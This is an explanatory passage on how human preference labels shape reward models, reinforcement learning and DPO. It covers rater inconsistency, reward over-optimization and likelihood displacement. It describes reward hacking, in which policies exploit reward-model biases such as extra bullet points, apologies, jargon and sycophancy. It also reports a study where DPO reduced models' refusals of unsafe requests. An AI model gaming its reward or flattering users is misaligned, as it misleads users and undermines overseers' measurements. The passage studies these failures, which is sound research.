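A response's form affects how useful it is, as NVIDIA recognises in its rules, so raters who consider form aren't necessarily making a mistake. One Community Alignment rater preferred a bike tour set out in stages because "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". A preference for a style is legitimate if the style helps the reader with the task, but suspect if it only makes the response seem better, for instance by making errors harder to notice.

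In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of five AI judges chose it 73–97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the AI judges are biased and that Markdown has no real advantage in readability.

The gap between people and AI judges is clear, but 30 pairs are too few to settle the question of readability. The true rate for people could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, and even a precise figure would show only what people like. To find out whether headings help, researchers could measure how quickly readers find a fact or how much they remember, just as Park and colleagues measured whether readers noticed errors.

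People also differ in what helps them. Movva and colleagues found that the choice between lists and paragraphs was the most divisive feature in Community Alignment. Raters overall strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and the strength of the preference varied with age, gender and education. A majority vote would count the preference for paragraphs as a mistake, even though those raters may just read differently.

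The same test applies to confidence. A rater has good reason to prefer a plain answer to one full of needless caveats if the plain answer is right. HH-RLHF's raters may have disliked hedging because it so often replaced an answer. But their choices don't record which hedges were needless, so the labels also count against justified doubt.

A style can also suit one part of a response and not another. In the debt example, bullet points might well help the user compare the interest with the likely return on an investment, but they would probably not help in a list of reasons not to feel ashamed.

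### Does a choice always reflect a preference?

These analyses all assume that the raters had preferences to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many did not, citing sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are concerned with questions about values, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

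In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave barely related answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A rater who has to pick one of two equally good greetings may likewise have no preference, but the label will look the same as one that records a firm conviction.

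Other people do have relevant views but form a judgment only when asked, from whatever considerations are on their mind. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. For example, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. A rater comparing the debt responses might think first of the money on one day and of the user's shame on another.

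Raters can also have firm preferences for different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. In the debt example, all three would pick A, because it contains the sums, the reassurance and the offer of a budget. Their agreement would look like strong evidence of a shared standard. They would disagree only on another pair, such as a warm response with no figures and a cold one with accurate figures. This disagreement would look like a clash of values, although clearer instructions might remove it.

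### Testing raters for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues propose detecting weak preferences by asking the same thing more than once. A rater with a real preference should give similar answers when an item is repeated later, reworded without changing its meaning, or shown with the two responses swapped. The rater's answers to related items should also be consistent with each other. None of these checks would reveal a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that rater answers consistently. Interviews or comparisons between groups of raters are better suited to finding such differences in interpretation.

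They applied the idea to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored models' responses on a scale of 1 to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person had scored identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

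Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four more looked like carelessness or confusion; for example, one person gave 47 points to a response that only repeated the prompt. Only one case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

The researchers classified a case as a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about such content, so their finding that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes follows almost directly from the method. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

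Some of the swings may also have a simpler explanation. PRISM shows people responses from several models at once. If a person scores these responses relative to one another, the same greeting could get a high score when it is the best of its batch and a low score when it is the worst.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100, rather than choices between responses. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its output while suppressing automatic shutdown.

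The rate varied from 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs to 24% for the reactor prompts. That fits the idea that wording matters most when the subject is unfamiliar. But only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably see a difference between sabotaging a reactor and pushing it too hard.

The paper's broader figure for PluriHarms is that 36% of ratings of similar prompts were inconsistent. This is harder to accept because more than half of those comparisons involve prompts that the researchers expected people to rate differently.

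### Do inconsistent raters change the result?

Random inconsistency matters more if it doesn't average out, and Ghafouri and colleagues use the PluriHarms ratings to argue that it doesn't. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

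The half of the raters with the lower ratios rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. This is the gap between the two halves, though the paper's abstract describes it as the shift in mean ratings caused by filtering out the inconsistent raters. Removing one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and labelling a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Their headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed counts, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came only from the consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half. If the 18.6% includes both sets of prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters flips only about 11%.

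Even 11% would be a serious effect for safety data, but the measure of inconsistency is questionable. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 gets a low ratio, while someone who gives 20 to a request for help avoiding self-harm and 95 to a request for methods gets a high one, even though the second person may be reading more carefully. The results show that people with different rating habits reach different verdicts, but not that the stricter half's preferences are more genuine.

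Ratings may also exaggerate how unstable choices are. A person who scores everything 20 points lower when tired will look inconsistent on a 100-point scale but still pick the same response from every pair. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct than answering an abstract question.

Defenders of current practice can reply with random utility theory, the view of choice behind the Bradley-Terry model. On this view, a rater who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A. Training on that preference seems reasonable, because a developer who wants to serve people across many moods and situations should care about the average preference.

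Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they argue that a random-utility model cannot distinguish them from two other cases. The rater may have no preference at all, or the variation may follow something the model should not learn, such as the order of the responses or the wording of the question. More elaborate models can include such influences, but only if someone already knows they are there.

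The second case is clearly a problem, since a consistent pull towards, say, the first response does not average out. Missing preferences are less obviously harmful. Suppose 88% of raters with an opinion pick A, but half of all raters have no opinion and choose at random. A then wins 69% of the time and its lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, but it still ranks higher.

A reward model can underweight a feature that some raters don't check. Suppose everyone notices bullet points, and 88% prefer them when nothing else differs. Only half check the arithmetic, and 88% of those prefer the correct answer. Bullet points are then worth 2 points and correctness only 0.8, so a reward model that adds these up will score a wrong answer with bullet points above a correct one without them, even though raters who check the arithmetic value the two features equally. The features that are hardest to judge lose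 the most weight. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that factual accuracy is one of them, because factual errors lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did.

Developers could measure the problem in their own data by repeating some pairs, which would show directly how often raters reverse a choice. Ratings give only indirect evidence of this. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether giving inconsistent raters less weight leads to a better reward model.

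## How do reward models and reinforcement learning extend a choice to new responses?

Training on a rater's choice of A over B in the debt example can change how a model writes about packing lists and geography, even though the rater expressed no view about either. This happens in two steps. First, the reward model learns from the choice and assigns scores to any response to any prompt. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy more likely to write responses that score well.

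### One update on one pair

Training on the debt pair changes network weights that also produce every other score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how far the effect reaches in a simplified case, where training adjusts only the last layer of the reward model. After one small step on a pair, the score of any other response y to any other prompt x changes by about

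η × (1 − p) × h(x, y) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

h is the network's internal state, a long list of numbers computed from the prompt and response together. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. As before, η is the step size and p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. A new response's score rises if its internal state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's.

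Suppose four entries of h record bullet points, warmth, terseness and a closing offer of help. A is (1, 1, 0, 1) and B is (0, 0, 1, 0), so the difference is (1, 1, −1, 1). With η = 0.1 and p = 0.5, a neutral packing list with bullet points and a closing offer, (1, 0, 0, 1), gains 0.1 points. The answer "Lima" to a question about Peru's capital is terse and has none of the other features, so it loses 0.05 points. One such step changes scores very little, but a feature that separates chosen from rejected responses in thousands of pairs gains weight repeatedly.

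Real networks may not spread credit this evenly. Because h also depends on the prompt, it may represent terseness towards an ashamed user quite differently from terseness in a geography answer. Training on one would then have little effect on the other. Razin and colleagues note that the structure of these internal states comes largely from the language model the reward model is built on. Training usually adjusts the whole network, which adds further terms to the formula, but their experiments with full training still matched the formula's predictions.

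In one experiment, researchers trained reward models to score four handwritten expressions of agreement above four of disagreement. The reward models then ranked paraphrases of these responses correctly every time, even for new prompts. This generalization is useful, but training doesn't separate a response's meaning from features such as bullet points, so it also extends the preference to features that merely accompanied what the rater approved of. Some of a reward model's preferences don't come from the pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model.

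### Five features that can mislead reward models

To measure how much weight a feature has gained, researchers need pairs that differ in little else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs for five features that are common in AI-written text:

- Length, meaning extra words that add little information.
- Structure, meaning lists in place of prose.
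- Jargon that the question does not call for.
- Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user.
- Vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite one response to each of 100 questions so that it contained more of the feature. The model then rewrote that version to remove the addition. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. In one pair about exercise, the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version uses "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice served as the standard.

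Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs, disagreed with the majority human preference in 39.4% of cases on average. They disagreed only about 15% of the time on structure, because people usually preferred the structured version too, and the models chose it 89.5% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They chose sycophantic versions no more often than people did, but often in different pairs, so they still disagreed 40.6% of the time. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

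Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these leanings in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one of the two responses used a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Even a 54.4% preference for jargon can have a large effect. In the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a lead of 0.18 points. A reward model that learned exactly this lead would score the jargon version higher in every pair where nothing else differs, and so would choose it 100% of the time. Part of the gap between people and reward models therefore comes from counting which version scores higher and ignoring by how much. This makes the bias look larger in the percentages than in the underlying scores, but reinforcement learning can still exploit a small lead in every response it trains on.

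The tilt in the training data explains only part of the reward models' preference for these features. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models' choices. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the change of sign matters more, because it means that people leaned slightly against the features on average while the models leaned towards them.

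One possible reason is that jargon may often come with real expertise in ordinary responses, a confound that the edited pairs remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues add that isolating a feature may make it more noticeable, which could change how people judge it.

### How much does the prompt matter?

If a reward model ignored the prompt, a preference for brevity in a summary would become a preference for brevity everywhere.

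In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematical reasoning by deleting the question and scoring the solution alone. The scores changed less than when they deleted half of the solution, and the ranking of candidate solutions stayed largely the same. They also used a reward model to pick the best of several solutions on four benchmarks. Without selection, the solutions were right 64.4% of the time on average. Picking from 16 candidates raised this to 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. With four candidates, the figures were 66.2% and 65.3%, so the question accounted for half of the 1.8-point gain.

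This result supports only a limited conclusion. Deleting the question removes little information, because a worked solution usually repeats the quantities in the question and shows what it is solving for. The scores changed more when Xu and colleagues paired solutions with the wrong questions or changed the numbers in the question than when they deleted it, so the reward models did compare question and solution when they had both. These models had also learned from labels of correct and incorrect reasoning, not from preference pairs.

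Reward models for general chat give scores that depend on the prompt as well as the response. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored responses under prompts from other conversations. Swapping in a random prompt lowered one model's helpfulness score by an average of 3.6 standard deviations. Across models, the match between a response and its own prompt affected the score 4 to 18 times as much as the response by itself. Deleting the earlier turns of a conversation also changed the final response's score, by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations.

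It is fairly easy to detect that a response answers the wrong question, but harder for a reward model to identify which of several good responses suits a particular user. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt for which that response was the most suitable of the four. In one set about armed robbery, a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

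The best of 24 reward models preferred the suitable response in 69.97% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result for picking it out of all four responses was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, so some of the intended answers may be debatable. But the prompts were written to signal the preferred style, which made the test easier than the debt example, where the user gives no hint about bullet points. A reward model that often misses an explicit request for a style is unlikely to work out from context when a style is unwelcome.

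Reward model scores can also be compared across prompts, although raters never make such comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain them. In practice, these comparisons still carry useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, people had given the selected responses an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for the whole pool. When an estimate of each prompt's average score was subtracted before selection, the selected responses' average rating fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, even though the rankings within each prompt stayed the same.

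Three of the six reward models in this test were trained only on pairs. A likely explanation is that features that make one response preferred over another to the same prompt, such as correctness, also distinguish well-answered prompts from badly answered ones. This kind of extension helped here, but the pairs did not guarantee that it would.

### Reinforcement learning searches for high scores

During reinforcement learning, the policy gradually moves towards responses that the reward model rates highly, whether or not people would.

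In the earlier calculation, the reward model gives 0.3 for correctness and 0.9 for each bullet point, so the responses that raters chose score 3, but a wrong answer with ten bullet points scores 9. No rater saw an answer with ten bullet points. The reward model extended the trend it had learned from answers with zero to three. A policy that sometimes adds an extra bullet point will score slightly higher each time and learn to add more.

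*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. An apology may well be right in the responses where raters approved of it, but training a policy to get high scores from this model encourages it to apologise in other responses too.

Researchers call the result reward over-optimization or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known measurements of it in 2023. They trained policies against one reward model and checked them with a stronger "gold" reward model that stood in for people. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the first model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this pattern as a standard failure to guard against.

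More data of the same kind may not prevent it. The reward model learns from the starting model's responses, but the policy's responses become different as it trains. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that, because of this shift, even unlimited training data need not lead to the best policy. It proposes retraining the reward model on the existing pairs, giving more weight to those that resemble what the policy now writes. This helps only to the extent that such pairs exist, so it can't correct the reward for ten bullet points if no pair contains anything like them.

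### Over-optimization in 2025 and 2026

Researchers first measured this problem on reward models, but it also occurs with rubrics, the lists of criteria that many developers now have an AI judge check one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a training run on medical questions in which the policy's score on its training rubrics and its score on a separate health benchmark at first rose together. The benchmark score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the score measured outside the training rubrics fell 22 points from its peak.

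In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that such failures involve responses unlike the judged ones. They trained a reward model to compress each response into a short summary that keeps mainly what predicts preferences. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked responses were consistently far from the starting model's responses in this compressed form, while normal responses stayed close. They used GPT-4 to identify the hacked responses, so the result depends partly on its judgment. They use the distance as a warning sign and as a penalty during training.

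The more common safeguard is the penalty on drift described earlier, which discourages any change in word probabilities. Miao and colleagues object that it also blocks useful changes. Caution about the reward model can also limit improvement. In the benchmark from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard method that prepares for the worst plausible reward model reached a lower peak gold score than ordinary reinforcement learning.

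Correcting one known bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty during reinforcement learning. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They prove that a successful correction, a swap of one bias for another and an overcorrection can look identical on a fixed set of test responses, even to someone who knows the true reward of each response. The difference appears only in the responses the policy writes after training.

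Optimizing against a reward model can still be useful. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, from 7% to 37%. Even in the medical run, the model really did improve over the first 240 steps. But the developers could not have known when to stop from the training score alone, because it was still rising at the end.

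### One score for every token

The reward model gives a response one score, but reinforcement learning has to adjust the probability of each token, the word or piece of a word that the policy produces at each step. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much of the score to attribute to each token.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has a simple answer. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm gives each an advantage:

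advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four responses to the debt question score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71. The best response therefore has an advantage of 1 / 0.71 = 1.41, the middle two have 0 and the worst has −1.41. Adding the same amount to all four scores would leave these advantages unchanged, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt doesn't affect them.

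Every token of the best response receives the 1.41. If that response gives sound advice but claims that 22% interest on $5,000 costs about $110 a year, when it costs $1,100, training makes the false claim more likely along with the advice. Every token of the worst response receives −1.41, including any correct arithmetic.

Much of this error averages out over many groups. If the false sentence appears equally often in high- and low-scoring responses, the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely roughly cancel. If the reward model penalizes the sentence, responses containing it will tend to score below average, and it will become rarer. Sharing the score equally therefore mainly makes learning slow and noisy.

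The errors that don't average out come from the reward model. If it scores detailed answers highly and doesn't penalize false sums, and detailed answers contain more false sums, training will make false sums more common, however many responses the policy generates.

Noise becomes a bigger problem when training combines several rewards, such as correctness and format. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) notes that each token then receives the sum of all the advantages, most of which have nothing to do with it. Its method gives each reward mainly to the tokens that affect it. In the study, this produced better average results on all three tasks and six models than spreading the same advantages evenly across tokens.

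### Dividing the score more finely

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a value function, a second network that reads the response so far and predicts its final score. A token's credit depends mainly on how it changes that prediction. If the predicted score is 1.5 before the false sentence and 1.2 after it, the sentence as a whole receives about −0.3, even though the response ends up with a good score. GRPO drops the value function, which avoids training another large network but gives up this way of assigning different credit to different sentences.

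Several methods from 2026 try to distinguish between the tokens in a response without a value function. Hu and colleagues estimate how much the reward model's score would rise or fall if the policy made each token more likely. They use this estimate to give each token a weight between 0.25 and 4, with an average of 1, and multiply the response's advantage by that weight. In one example, a response with a positive advantage corrected "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece", and the word "accurately" in it received a very high weight.

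Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, work with reward models that score reasoning step by step. They estimate how much replacing each token with a blank one would change the step's score. Each token then receives the step's score plus a bonus proportional to the size of its influence, whether it raised or lowered the score. For example, if a step scores 1, a token that accounts for a fifth of the total influence gets 1.1. Rewarding helpful tokens and penalising harmful ones worked less well in their tests.

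Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing one score directly among tokens is a mistake, because raters judge units of meaning, for example whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and a single token often has no meaning by itself. Their method replaces each sentence with alternatives, records how the reward model's score changes, and divides the score among the sentences based on those changes. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

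The table shows how these methods would treat the tokens of the false sentence in the response with an advantage of 1.41.

| Method | Credit for the false sentence |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.41 for every token |
| PPO with a value function | Negative if the predicted score falls |
| Hu and colleagues | Between 0.35 and 5.66 for each token |
| Wu and colleagues | Lower than 1.41 if the reward model marks that step as wrong, and higher if it marks it as right |
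| Chen and colleagues | A positive share, as long as the response's total is positive |

In a response that beat its group's average, Hu and colleagues' method can therefore only encourage a false sentence less than the rest of the response. Like GRPO, it can discourage the sentence only when it appears in a response that scored below average.

### Does finer credit recover what the rater judged?

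Finer credit often improves results. By weighting the tokens in each response differently, Hu and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval win rate of their 14-billion-parameter base model to 50%, compared with 37% for GRPO. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response reduced it to 33%, so the gain depended on giving the right tokens more weight. For a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions, the gain was less than one percentage point, within the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues raised one model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 48.0% to 53.8%. But when Hu and colleagues tried Wu and colleagues' method on general chat, it did slightly worse than GRPO on AlpacaEval.

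These results show that the weights help the policy learn, but not that they match the rater's reasons. All the methods in the table take their information from a reward model's scores. The value function predicts those scores, and the other methods measure how the scores change when the text changes. If a rater picked A for its advice but the reward model learned to score bullet points highly, perfect credit assignment would credit the bullet points. It would also raise the score faster than GRPO does, and so might reach over-optimization sooner.

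Hu and colleagues' results mildly suggest that reward scores can rise more than quality does. Their method raised an 8-billion-parameter base model's average reward from 4.55 to 11.80, while its AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 9.7% to 12.6%. The two scales are not directly comparable, and the win rate did rise, so this is not over-optimization. However, an AI judge determines the win rate, and it may share some of the reward model's biases.

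In mathematics, a reward model can learn from labels on individual steps, so a low score for a step has some basis in a judgment about that step. The preference pairs used for chat contain no judgment about any part of a response. Chen and colleagues are right that this leaves open how to divide credit within a response, but moving from tokens to sentences doesn't supply the missing information. If a sentence is changed, the resulting change in the reward model's score is still a prediction from choices between whole responses.

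A rater may prefer A for qualities that don't belong to any one sentence, such as its warmth or the order of its points. Omissions are even harder to locate in the text. If a rater marks a response down because it never asks whether 22% is the card's actual rate, no token in it contains the fault. Reinforcement learning can still correct the omission if some of the sampled responses ask the question and the reward model scores them higher. In the debt pair, neither response asks, so the rater's choice provides no evidence that asking should score higher.

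## How does DPO extend a choice without a separate reward model?

DPO starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning, and with enough data and a flexible enough policy it would reach the same result. With real data, its loss controls only how much more likely the chosen response becomes relative to the rejected one. Both can become less likely, and then responses that no rater saw become more likely.

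### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

As before, the aim is a policy π whose responses have a high average reward after subtracting the penalty for drift from the starting model π₀:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turns this into a loss on preference pairs. The derivation has four steps:

1. Find the best policy for a given reward. It is π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), which multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is best because the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and π*. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.
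2. Rearrange the formula to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
3. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels from the difference.
4. Replace π* with the policy in training and minimise the usual loss:

L = −log σ(β log(π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)))

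The cancellation makes DPO practical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and can't feasibly be computed. Z(x) cancels only because pairwise choices don't change when the same constant is added to the reward of every response to a prompt.

The first step also shows that when β is small, a small difference in reward changes the policy a lot. Suppose A's reward is two points above B's and β is 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by e^20, or about 485 million. If A is 200 tokens long, making each of its tokens about 10% likelier is enough to raise the odds that much.

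### How the label reaches every token

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the implicit reward becomes

β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) = Σ β log(π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens))

where yₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the whole response. A training step pushes up the log-probability of every token in the chosen response and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one. The strength of the push is the same for all of them: β × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards currently give to the rater's choice.

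In the debt example, DPO pushes up the probability of A's advice, sums, bullet points, reassurance and closing offer, and pushes down the probability of every phrase in B, including any that were accurate. GRPO also treats all the tokens of a response alike, but it trains on responses that the policy has just written.

If both responses open with the same words, DPO's push toward the preferred response and its push away from the rejected one cancel exactly on those words, because their context is also identical. After the first difference, a word that appears in both responses has a different context in each, so the pushes on it cancel only in part. Equal pushes can also change token probabilities by different amounts, since a token that is already almost certain can hardly become more likely.

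Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that DPO can nevertheless learn which tokens matter. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. The implicit reward changed at the tokens with the errors and stayed much the same for the rest.

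This could happen because harmless words appear in both chosen and rejected summaries, so the training updates that raise and lower their probability roughly cancel over thousands of pairs. But the evidence is a handful of examples, which Rafailov and colleagues call qualitative. They also prove that DPO can represent any reward that assigns values to individual tokens, as long as the two responses start from the same prompt. Whether it learns the right reward depends on the data. For example, if bullet points always accompany good advice, the updates that affect bullet points never cancel.

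### The loss constrains only the gap

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start with a log-probability of −20, and β is 0.1. The table shows several pairs of log-probabilities that training could produce.

| Chosen response's log-probability | Rejected response's log-probability | Loss | Chosen response's probability compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −20 | 0.69 | The same |
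| −10 | −25 | 0.20 | About 22,000 times higher |
| −20 | −35 | 0.20 | The same |
| −25 | −40 | 0.20 | About 148 times lower |
| −35 | −50 | 0.20 | About 3.3 million times lower |

In the fourth row, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 and 0.1 × (−20) = −2. The gap is 1.5, so the loss is −log σ(1.5) = 0.20. The loss has fallen from 0.69 even though the model has become far less likely to write the response that the rater picked. Every row after the first has the same gap and therefore the same loss.

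When the chosen response's probability falls, researchers call it likelihood displacement. Since probabilities add up to 1, any probability the pair loses must go to other responses, but the DPO loss does not determine which ones. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the data contain no preference signal for a response that never appears in them. How that response's probability changes depends on how the network's shared weights connect it to the responses that do appear.

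Whether a fall in A's probability is harmful depends on which responses gain that probability. The exact wording of A was always improbable, and nobody needs the model to reproduce it, so the user loses nothing if the probability goes to other responses that advise repaying the debt. But if it goes to warm, bulleted responses that recommend investing, training has worked against what the rater wanted. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the first case benign and the second catastrophic.

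### Preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time to show that catastrophic displacement can occur without complicated data. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. The researchers first trained the models to imitate the preferred tokens, then used DPO to train them to prefer one token to another, for example "No" to "Never".

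In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When the same researchers trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. Pairs with opposite meanings did less damage. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were other spellings of "yes".

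DPO can extend a choice to other tokens because the model computes every token's probability from the same internal state. Each token has a list of numbers called its unembedding. The model multiplies this list by the internal state, entry by entry, and adds the products to get the token's logit. The higher the logit, the likelier the token. When DPO trains on a preference for "No" over "Never", it moves the internal state in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". This also raises the logit of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

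An invented example with two numbers per token shows the effect. The first number stands for agreement and the second for how ordinary the word is. "No" is (−2, 1) and "Never" is (−3, 0), so the difference is (1, 1). Suppose training adds exactly this difference to the internal state and changes nothing else:

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
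| No | (−2, 1) | −1 | 80% | 9% |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 | 15% | 91% |

The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 16 to about 118, so the preference is satisfied. But "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. The remaining difference is that "No" is slightly less negative and more ordinary, and "Yes" fits that description better than "No".

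For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the model's internal states over all the tokens of each response, multiplies the two totals together as above, and subtracts the chosen response's total multiplied by itself. A high score means the model represents the responses as similar. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each internal state separately, which real networks don't allow.

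The measure still worked on real data. The researchers sorted the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the further the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict the fall. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. In the debt pair, the chosen response is longer and the two responses recommend opposite things, so it would probably be among the safer pairs.

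### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

In the more worrying experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*, the researchers took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred to a response that complied. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model picked the better one.

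After DPO, refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. A choice between two refusals concerns how to refuse, perhaps more politely or with a better explanation, and doesn't favour complying. Yet training made both refusals less likely and compliant responses more likely, just as training on a choice between "No" and "Never" made "Yes" more likely. This is an extreme form of overextension, because the model became more likely to give a kind of response that the judge would have ranked below either option.

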